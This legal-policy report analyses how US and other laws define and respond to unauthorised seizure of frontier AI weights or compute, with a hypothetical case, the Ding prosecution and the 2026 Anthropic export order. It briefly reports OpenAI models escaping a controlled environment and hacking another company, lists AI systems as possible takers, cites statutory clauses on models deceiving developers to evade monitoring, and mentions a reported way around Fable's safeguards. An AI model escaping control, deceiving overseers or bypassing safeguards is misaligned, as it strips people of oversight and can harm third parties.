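# Legal Triggers for Classifying Unauthorised Seizure of Frontier AI Compute or Model Weights

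## What a seizure is and what a legal trigger does

A legal trigger is a rule that ties a duty or a power to a defined set of facts. Depending on the rule, once the decision-maker it names finds those facts, a company must file a report, an official may issue an order, or a court may impose a penalty. Since 2025, US lawmakers have drafted several such triggers for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some cover cases in which a person or an AI system takes control of a frontier model's weights, or of the computers that train and run such models, without the right to do so. This report calls both kinds of taking "seizure", which is not a statutory term. Most of these triggers are in bills that Congress has not passed, but California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, is already law.

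### Weights, compute and frontier models

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, estimated that a frontier model's weights took up terabytes, and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs chips to run the stolen copy, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Newer models have long overtaken the ones behind these figures, but weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training one.

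Weights are also clearly defined. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques behind a model, which sit in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. An investigator can often establish whether a particular file has left a particular server, but it is much harder to show that an idea has left a company. A trigger that names only weights does not cover the taking of these ideas.

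"Compute" can mean the chips, data centres and management software that developers use to train and run models, or an amount of calculation, counted in operations. The usual legal test for a "frontier model" is the number of operations used to train it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compares several versions of this test. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, and California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, both set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" above 10^25, a tenth of that. RAND instead defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development.

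### A copy and a takeover

A person who copies weights leaves the developer with everything it had before. The model still runs and customers notice nothing. A skilled intruder can copy the file without altering the original, so the owner may never learn of the theft, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of RAND's work. The owner also cannot recall the copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that once a developer publishes weights, anyone who has downloaded them can modify, host or redistribute the model where the developer cannot see it. That paper concerns deliberate release, but the owner's position is much the same once a thief has moved the file out of reach. Even if police recover a stolen drive, they can hardly prove that no second copy exists.

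Whoever takes control of a computing cluster deprives its owner of its use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains this by two properties of compute. It is rivalrous, because a chip working for one user cannot do another user's work at the same moment, and excludable, because whoever possesses the chips can disconnect the network or the power. The paper concludes that an owner who detects hackers can easily expel them. This argument is conceptual, not based on a record of incidents, and it assumes that the rightful operator still controls the building and the administrator accounts. That assumption fails if soldiers occupy the machine room or a chief executive locks out the administrators. They then control the power switch, and ending their control takes a court or a police force.

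A takeover of compute can also lead to the loss of weights, because whoever controls a cluster that holds them may be able to copy them out. That loss is permanent, even if the owner regains the cluster within hours. Intervention is useful for as long as a takeover lasts, but to prevent copying it must come before or during the transfer, which may be short.

### Who the taker may be

Drafters have at least six kinds of taker to consider:

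- An outside thief. A criminal gang breaks into a developer's servers and offers the weights for sale.
- An insider. An engineer copies the weights before leaving for a competitor.
- A foreign state. An intelligence service plants software in a data centre and extracts the file over several months.
- The company's own leadership. A chief executive orders staff to run a model on the company's cluster for a private purpose that the board has forbidden.
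- A government. A ministry sends officers to occupy a data centre without any statute or court order that permits it.
- An AI system acting by itself. In July 2026, as the Washington Examiner reported, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction.

Unlike a criminal gang, a chief executive or a government can usually claim plausibly to be acting with permission, since they normally grant permission or make the law. Company security also helps less against them. RAND's recommendations, for instance, are measures for AI organisations to adopt themselves, and a taker who runs the organisation can switch such measures off. If the taker is an AI system, a statute that forbids "a person" from taking weights may not apply. Even if it does, only the people around the system can be fined or imprisoned.

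### The seven parts of a trigger

A hypothetical case shows what a legal trigger has to settle. A developer called Larkfield keeps the weights of a frontier model on its own cluster. On Tuesday night, an engineer authorised to test the model but not to download it copies all the weights to a server abroad. The security team notices unusual outbound traffic on Thursday morning and by noon believes the weights have been taken. Nobody has been harmed. A national statute requires a developer to notify a national agency within 24 hours of forming a reasonable belief that someone has copied frontier weights without the developer's permission.

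| Part | What it settles | Larkfield's case |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which thing the rule protects | Weights of a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train |
| Act | What the taker must have done | Copied the file to an outside server |
| Lack of authority | Why the taker had no right to do it | Her permission covered testing only |
| Threshold | How much must have happened | A copy is enough; the statute asks for no injury or damage |
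| Decision-maker and evidence standard | Who decides, and how sure they must be | Larkfield, on reasonable belief, which it reached at noon on Thursday |
| Deadline | How soon, and from what moment the clock runs | 24 hours from that belief, so noon on Friday |
| Consequence | What follows | A duty to report, with a fine for silence |

Small changes in the facts or the wording could change the outcome. If the engineer had copied a smaller model from below the 10^26 threshold, the rule would not have covered the copying, even if that model was nearly as capable. If the chief executive had approved the transfer against the board's wishes, the case would depend on whether the chief executive had the authority to do so. And if the reporting period had started when the weights were copied, rather than when Larkfield came to believe they had been taken, the company would have missed the deadline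 before it knew of the theft.

A harm qualifier would make the largest change. Under it, an event counts only if it has caused death, injury or a stated amount of damage. Larkfield would then not have to report on Friday, but might have to a year later, after someone had used the copy to injure people. In the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack publishes, the clause on weights includes a harm qualifier of death or bodily injury.

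### Reporting, emergency powers and punishment

Larkfield's statute contains a reporting trigger, which only passes information to an agency. An agency that hears early can warn other developers or start looking for the copy. A mistaken report wastes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment, so the trigger can rest on thin evidence and cover a wide range of events. A 2026 draft of the AI Incident Reporting Act, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, covers dangers that caused no harm only by luck, for example because a user did not intend any. It lets the responsible Secretary set the deadline for a first report, within an outer limit.

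An emergency trigger gives a government the power to stop something. For example, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an order could follow either a loss-of-control event (broadly, a model acting in ways its developer does not intend or cannot stop) or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

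Speed matters most for emergency triggers, because an order helps only while the taker still depends on equipment the order's recipient can switch off. If the engineer had hijacked Larkfield's cluster, a shutdown on Thursday would have ended her control. But she copied the file, so a shutdown would cut off Larkfield's customers and leave the server abroad running. A wrongful order is harmful in either case, so emergency triggers usually require more evidence than reporting triggers, and a review soon after the order.

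A punishment trigger can work more slowly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation and thereby obtain information from it. Prosecutors may need months or years to prove such a case without defeating the law's purpose. But the definition has to be clear before the act, so that people know what the law forbids. Penalties can also fall on someone other than the taker. The Washington Examiner reports that the Kill Switch bill would expose developers to penalties of as much as $20 million per violation. These penalties enforce the developers' duties under the bill rather than punish the theft of a model.

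Confusing these functions produces bad thresholds. Death or a large loss is a sensible ground for a heavier sentence, but making either a condition for reporting delays the warning until after the harm. A prison term requires far stronger evidence than the reasonable belief that is enough to justify notifying an agency. If a bill contains several kinds of trigger, each needs its own threshold and evidence standard, even if they share a definition of what was taken.

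### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which depend on specific facts, from standards, which call for judgement. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", but some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe and some below it is dangerous. The number is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the law's purpose. A proxy is overinclusive where it covers conduct that the purpose does not require it to cover, and underinclusive where it misses conduct that it should cover. The paper calls it "misspecification" when a proxy fails to serve the law's purpose.

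The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how a legal definition can leave a gap. Its parties promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a system that sent missiles along an orbital path and brought them down before they completed a circuit. Under the treaty's terms, the missiles had never been in orbit, and the parties closed the gap only in 1979. A trigger for seizures could fail in the same way. If it applied only when weights left the developer's network, it would not cover someone who seized the model by staying inside the network and running it on the developer's own machines.

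A broad legal trigger also causes problems. Read literally, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who share a password with a partner or look at social media at work, and prosecutors charged defendants for breaching a website's terms of service before the courts narrowed the statute. A duty to report any "improper access" to a frontier model would probably produce many reports about employees who had opened the wrong folder, and an agency might take longer to reach the report about Larkfield as a result.

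Numerical rules also become outdated. In 1991, US export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more revisions, to 85,000 million in 2000, according to the Institute for Law & AI. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but controls of this type stayed in force until 2006.

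The 10^26 threshold is open to the same process. It uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that compute has already become a weaker proxy. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. They also expect the most powerful new models to exceed any threshold set now, which would eventually cover many models no longer at the frontier. They would apply frontier regulation to companies instead of individual models, for instance to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. In a seizure, this would quickly establish whose weights are covered, but not which of a company's many models justifies an emergency order.

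A common compromise is to put a broad definition in the statute and let an agency keep the numerical threshold up to date. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes two obstacles to this in US law. Ordinary rulemaking, with public notice and comment, takes from several months to several years. And since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress should expressly grant the power to define terms. The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Representative Lieu's website does this by directing the Secretary to update by rule which companies and technologies the law covers, considering factors such as how developers make their weights available. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires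 only an annual reassessment. The Center expects the definitions to diverge.

How much precision a trigger needs depends largely on who must apply it and when. Larkfield's security team has a day and perhaps no lawyer on shift, so it can apply "a copy of the weights has left our servers without permission" far more easily than "a serious compromise of model security". A Secretary considering a shutdown has advisers and intelligence reports and can work with a standard, provided someone reviews the decision soon. For cases that neither wording foresees, the Institute for Law & AI recommends a clause stating the law's purpose, so that courts can interpret the proxy in light of it. The institute concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work, though courts have relied on them in several important decisions.

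## What existing criminal, trade and emergency law already covers

Under existing law, a government that learned of Larkfield's loss could prosecute the engineer, freeze a foreign buyer's assets or forbid companies to export the model. But lawmakers wrote these powers to deal with hackers, commercial rivals, hostile states and wartime shortages, and none includes a category for the seizure of a frontier model. The government must first fit the seizure into an older category by showing that category's elements, the facts on which an offence or an order depends.

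| Law | Who classifies the event | On what evidence | Effect on a seizure under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | Prosecutors, then a jury | Probable cause to arrest; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Mainly punishes; an arrest may end a takeover |
| Computer Misuse Act (UK) | Police and prosecutors, then a court | Reasonable suspicion to arrest; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | The same |
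| Economic Espionage Act (US) | Prosecutors, then a jury | As for US computer crime | Mainly punishes |
| Civil trade-secret seizure order (US) | A federal judge, at the owner's request | The owner's sworn statement | Can stop the spread of a copy inside the country |
| Export controls (US) | The Commerce Department | Its own finding of risk | Stops companies that comply; punishes others later |
| Emergency economic powers and sanctions (US) | The President, then the Treasury or State Department | An official finding, which may rest on secret intelligence | Cuts a foreign taker off from US money and services |
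| Defense Production Act (US) | The President or an agency acting for him | A finding that national defence needs the measure | Obtains information or resources; has no stop order aimed at a taker |

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects nearly every computer with an internet connection. It makes it a crime to obtain information from such a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorisation, which fits a theft of weights. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for financial gain or the information is worth more than $5,000, and frontier weights are worth far more. Whether the Act covers an insider like Larkfield's engineer, who had a valid login, depends on how courts read "authorisation".

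Other parts of the Act apply to takeovers of compute. One offence covers obtaining something of value by fraud through unauthorised access. Using a computer counts on its own if the use is worth more than $5,000 in a year. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, an intruder using a thousand chips would pass that threshold after two and a half hours. Another offence covers intentional damage, which the Act defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. Locking administrators out of a cluster would probably qualify, but copying weights ordinarily would not, because the original file stays intact.

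Liability begins earlier under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits its basic offence by making a computer perform any function in order to gain access she knows is unauthorised, even if she fails. The Act's most serious offence, which Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. It carries up to 14 years in prison, or life in the worst cases. Because a significant risk is enough, the offence does not require actual harm, as SB 53's clause on weights does. Prosecutors would still have to show that taking a particular model created such a risk, and they would need expert evidence about what the model can do.

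Police can move faster than courts because they need much less evidence to arrest a suspect than a court needs to convict her. An arrest may end a takeover if she is running it from inside the country. But neither Act lets an official order a data centre to shut down or requires a victim to report the crime. Both Acts also depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them harder to apply if the taker is an AI system.

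### Trade secrets and seizure orders

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 protects trade secrets, whichever computer holds them. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a closed model almost certainly qualify, but published weights do not. If a developer's security was careless, a defendant may argue that its measures were not reasonable.

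The Act contains two offences. Theft of trade secrets requires the taker to intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and to intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. Economic espionage requires the taker to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Some takers might commit neither offence. An extremist who wants a model for an attack, or an activist who copies the weights to publish them, may not intend anyone's economic benefit and may have no connection with a foreign state.

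Of the laws in the table, the civil seizure order, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created, comes closest to a power to stop stolen weights from spreading. In "extraordinary circumstances", a trade secret's owner can ask a federal judge, without notifying the other side, to order officers to seize property that someone would otherwise use to spread the secret. The owner must show, among other things, that the other party would evade an ordinary injunction, that the harm would be immediate and irreparable, and that the party would destroy or hide the material if warned. The court holds a hearing within seven days of the order.

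Larkfield could apply for the order on Thursday afternoon, as soon as it had evidence to swear to. If the engineer had kept the weights on a drive in her flat, officers could collect it, perhaps before she made another copy, but they could not collect a server in another country. Larkfield would also need to know who has the file, and on Thursday it may know only that the file is gone.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

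The best-documented US prosecution for taking frontier AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the secrets described Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models. In the terms of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Ding took techniques. He did not take model weights or control of the machines. The case is mainly useful for showing how long each stage of a trade-secret prosecution can take.

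The copying dates below come from the first indictment, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes it. The later verdict announcement gives a slightly earlier end date, April 2023.

| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First upload to a personal account | 21 May 2022 | – |
| Last upload in the main series | 2 May 2023 | 346 |
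| Google learns of Ding's outside company, then finds the uploads | From 29 December 2023 | 241 |
| Indictment | 5 March 2024 | 67 |
| Guilty verdict on all 14 counts | 29 January 2026 | 695 |
| Judge acquits on the espionage counts | 20 August 2026 | 203 |
| Sentence | 1 September 2026 | 12 |

Ding's uploads went undiscovered for at least 587 days after the first one. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which prosecutors said got them past Google's data-loss detection systems. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

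Google had an earlier chance to find the copying in December 2023, when it detected Ding uploading more files from China, according to NPR's *Chinese national arrested and charged with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* (2024). Ding told the company's investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. About a week later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that Google learned three days after his resignation that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese company. Google then suspended his access, locked his laptop and found the earlier uploads in his network history.

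The criminal process then moved quickly at first. Google referred the matter to law enforcement, the FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, and a grand jury indicted him 67 days after Google learned of his company. But by then the last upload in the main series was ten months old. Google cut off his access itself, without a court order.

The espionage counts failed because the judge found too little evidence of Ding's knowledge or intent when the copying took place, from May 2022 to April 2023. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria had rejected the argument that a foreign government must sponsor or coordinate the theft, as Courthouse News reported, so the prosecution needed only to show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The jury convicted him, but the judge found that the evidence did not show this for the period of the copying. Evidence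 about his later intentions concerned September to December 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding applied for a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, after finishing the main series of uploads.

The seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stood, since that offence requires no link to a state. Each carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge imposed one year less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also imposed a fine, which Miller gives as $2,500 and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* as $25,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing his conviction.

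The case suggests that "foreign espionage" would work poorly as a category that has to be applied quickly. Investigators may know within days that someone has copied a file, but in this case it took more than four years to resolve at trial level whom the copying was meant to benefit, and the jury and the judge disagreed. A trigger that requires a foreign beneficiary before anyone can report or respond would depend on the fact that is hardest to establish.

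### Export controls and the 2025 rule on weights

US export-control law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, and in some cases to share them with a foreign person inside the United States. The Commerce Department decides which items need a licence, mainly through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

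In January 2025 the Biden administration used these powers to control model weights directly. Its rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, set a worldwide licence requirement for the unpublished weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the outcome as a policy of non-enforcement. The rule's definition of controlled weights is therefore still published, but the government has said it will not apply it.

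Enforcing that rule would have made one kind of theft easier to prosecute. If the engineer had sent Larkfield's weights to a server abroad without a licence, prosecutors would have needed to prove that she exported a controlled item and knew her conduct was unlawful. They would not have needed to prove a benefit to a foreign government, the element on which the case against Ding failed. Without a specific control on weights, her guilt under export law would probably depend on the file's destination, its user or its intended use. A thief who kept the file inside the country and shared it with no foreigner would have committed no export offence with or without that control.

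Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by unpublished letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They often precede a broader public rule. A letter needs no court approval, so Commerce can act as soon as it decides the risk justifies one.

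### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent such a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It required a licence to export or re-export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to transfer them within a foreign country. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it disabled both models for all users worldwide.

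No one had stolen the weights or taken over Anthropic's computers. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards that would give users Mythos's abilities. Those abilities included finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

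The government withdrew the measure in stages. On 26 June, 14 days after the first letter, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The temporary emergency measure thus led to something like a reporting duty, but one that covers a single company and rests on an agreement.

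Commerce relied on two provisions. One section of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the regulations allows Commerce to demand a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported abilities of the models gave the second ground some factual basis, but raises several legal difficulties:

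- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- Customers reached the models over the internet without receiving any file. Commerce's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, as outside export control.
- Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over such access, which suggests that Commerce lacked it.
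- A ground tied to particular countries supported a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Just Security criticised the order's secrecy and unprecedented breadth, and noted that other developers could not tell whether their own models faced the same risk. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argued that it should do so through a statutory process, according to DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government choosing a developer's customers.

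For a seizure, the order is encouraging mainly because the government got two frontier models taken offline the day it acted. But this depended on the company complying, and the worldwide shutdown was a side effect of a rule about foreigners. If the models had been easier to restrict by nationality, they would have stayed online for Americans. An American who took control of Anthropic's servers and used the models inside the United States would not have needed a licence under the letter. As in Larkfield's case, a shutdown also would not have affected a copy already taken.

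### Sanctions and emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block property and prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come at least in substantial part from outside the United States, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Act therefore does not cover a purely domestic takeover by a chief executive or an American gang.

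President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in a 2015 executive order on sanctions, and later presidents have amended the order and kept the emergency in force. The order allows the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State, to sanction people responsible for significant malicious cyber activity from abroad, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The government can base its decision on its own records, including secret intelligence, and need not warn the target. A foreign buyer of Larkfield's weights could therefore face sanctions long before a jury heard the engineer's case, if officials knew who the buyer was.

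Sanctions freeze assets within US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with the person named, but they do not recover stolen weights. They could limit the use of those weights, because an American cloud company would have to stop renting chips to a sanctioned customer, though a foreign state with its own data centres would lose little. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also bars the President from restricting the exchange of "informational materials", which helped TikTok and its users win court orders against a ban in 2020. Someone distributing weights might make a similar argument, since weights are information, but it is far from clear that a court would accept it for stolen weights.

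The State Department also sanctioned Linwei Ding's business network after his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions came years too late to serve as a response to the original copying.

### The Defense Production Act and wartime communications powers

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and allows the President to direct parts of the economy for national defence, a term Congress has since widened to include protecting critical infrastructure. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) places it first among eleven groups of existing powers that might help the US government oversee such models. Congress last renewed the Act in 2019, through September 2025, so any later use depends on an extension.

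The Defense Production Act's most useful power here is section 705, which allows the government to obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 appears to have relied on it in directing Commerce to make developers of powerful models report who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them. Commerce said it would begin requiring reports by late January 2024. Critics objected that the Act is meant for promoting production, not restricting it. Bullock and colleagues considered that objection legally dubious, but no court had tested it, and the order is no longer in force.

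A survey of this kind gives officials a list of who should hold which weights, which would help them recognise a theft. It does not require a company to notify the government when a copy leaves its control, unless the agency writes such a duty into its questions. Other parts of the Act allow the government to put its own contracts first and to allocate resources, and an agency could use these powers to claim time on a private cluster. That would be a seizure rather than a lawful requisition if the agency went beyond what the statute allows.

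Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 authorises the President to seize or close electronic "devices" in a national emergency, a term that might cover computers and servers. Bullock and colleagues think the government is unlikely to use this power for AI oversight. It was designed for radio equipment, and the statute has no test for whether someone has taken control of a model.

### Whether existing powers suffice

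The argument for relying on existing law is strongest where the aim is punishment. A jury convicted Ding of theft under a statute that does not mention AI, and a stolen weights file would in some respects be simpler evidence than thousands of pages about chips and software. Using existing law can also be faster. With the June order, Commerce acted in a field where Congress had not legislated, when a new bill would have taken months at best. Agencies could also make their existing powers more precise. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a holding category for items without a permanent classification. Developers would then have a common threshold without waiting for Congress.

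Bullock and colleagues conclude that existing powers could not support a full regime for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and spread of models. Responding to a seizure requires much less, so their conclusion does not settle whether existing powers are enough for that. However, their objection to creating a major regulatory system by executive decision does apply to the June order, which set worldwide conditions for using two commercial products on authority that Commerce had never claimed before.

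For seizures, the gap is narrower and mostly concerns warning of them and stopping them. None of the criminal statutes above obliges a developer to report a theft. The Ding case supports a new duty to report less than it first appears to, because Google did not know of the main copying for 19 months, and no deadline that runs from awareness could have shortened that period. A duty to report on suspicion might have brought in the FBI a few weeks earlier, when Google detected the December upload, but only if Google had doubted Ding's explanation. Better detection would have made a much larger difference than either kind of reporting duty.

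The lack of a clear stop order is harder to dismiss. A judge can order officers to collect a drive, and Commerce can forbid exports, but no provision in the table lets an official shut down a cluster because someone has taken control of it without authority. Officials would have to use a power written for another purpose and defend that use in court later. The June order also shows how much a rule's coverage depends on what it names. Commerce had earlier controlled weights, then controlled "models" and treated internet access to them as an export. Unlike a thief who copies the weights, an intruder who can only send requests to Larkfield's servers has access but no file.

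## Defining the taking of model weights

A law on the taking of model weights must specify whether access without copying counts as taking, whether someone must be hurt first, and whether a failed or partial theft counts. Eight texts from 2024 to 2026 bear on these questions. They share much of their wording, but small differences determine whether a developer has to report a theft.

California's 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, was vetoed, but its text is kept in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. SB 53 followed in 2025. New York and Illinois then passed similar statutes, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can sign it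 to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

The other three are federal proposals that Congress has not passed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its 22 July text, would set up federal oversight of frontier developers in general. The AI Incident Reporting Act, in the June draft from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, deals only with reporting. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4656, concerns companies that supply frontier models to the Department of Defense.

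| Text | What must happen to the weights | Must harm follow? | Do attempts count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape | No, but the event must demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm | Not named |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Yes: death or bodily injury | No |
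| EU Code of Practice | Exfiltration, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach | No injury needed | Not named |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | No | Not named |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Unauthorised access or theft, or evidence of exfiltration or material compromise | No | Yes, with a "credible prospect" of success |
| S. 4656 (proposed) | Theft, unauthorised access, unauthorised acquisition or exfiltration | No | Yes, on credible evidence; material vulnerabilities count too |

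### How the harm qualifier spread

Legislators added a harm qualifier to SB 53 late, limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September, lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

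Legislators required injury for the taking of weights and for the loss of control over a model, but not for deception. In the text that Counsel Stack publishes, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury if its behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Legislators could have used the same risk-based test for weights.

New York adopted California's wording. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a proposal almost identical to SB 53. Legislators won back some stronger provisions, but the weights clause was not among them. Hochul signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The Act and the Illinois statute both have the same weights clause as California's, including the condition of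 death or bodily injury.

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), as does the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. But the states' agreement on the harm qualifier is weak evidence for it, because the qualifier began as a concession to opponents in California and the other two states appear to have adopted it along with the rest of the text.

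In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which used California's wording on model weights but omitted its requirement that harm result. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes this change in its comparison with the state laws. The June draft also counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. By July, Obernolte's office had turned the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which replaced that broad category with actual harm from a catastrophic risk but left the weights clause unchanged. Since the drafters narrowed the adjacent category, they probably omitted the harm requirement from the weights clause on purpose.

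### The case for waiting for harm

Without the harm qualifier, trivial events such as an engineer opening the wrong folder or a test script loading the wrong model could count as unauthorised access and have to be reported. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report a developer submits. That office also deals with fires and earthquakes, and may have few staff who can tell a mistake from a theft.

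Death and injury are also easier to recognise than an increase in risk, which a developer could judge only by forecasting what a thief might do with the model. A company whose weights are stolen is the victim of a crime and has its own reasons to call the police, so a legislator could reasonably question threatening it with a fine as well.

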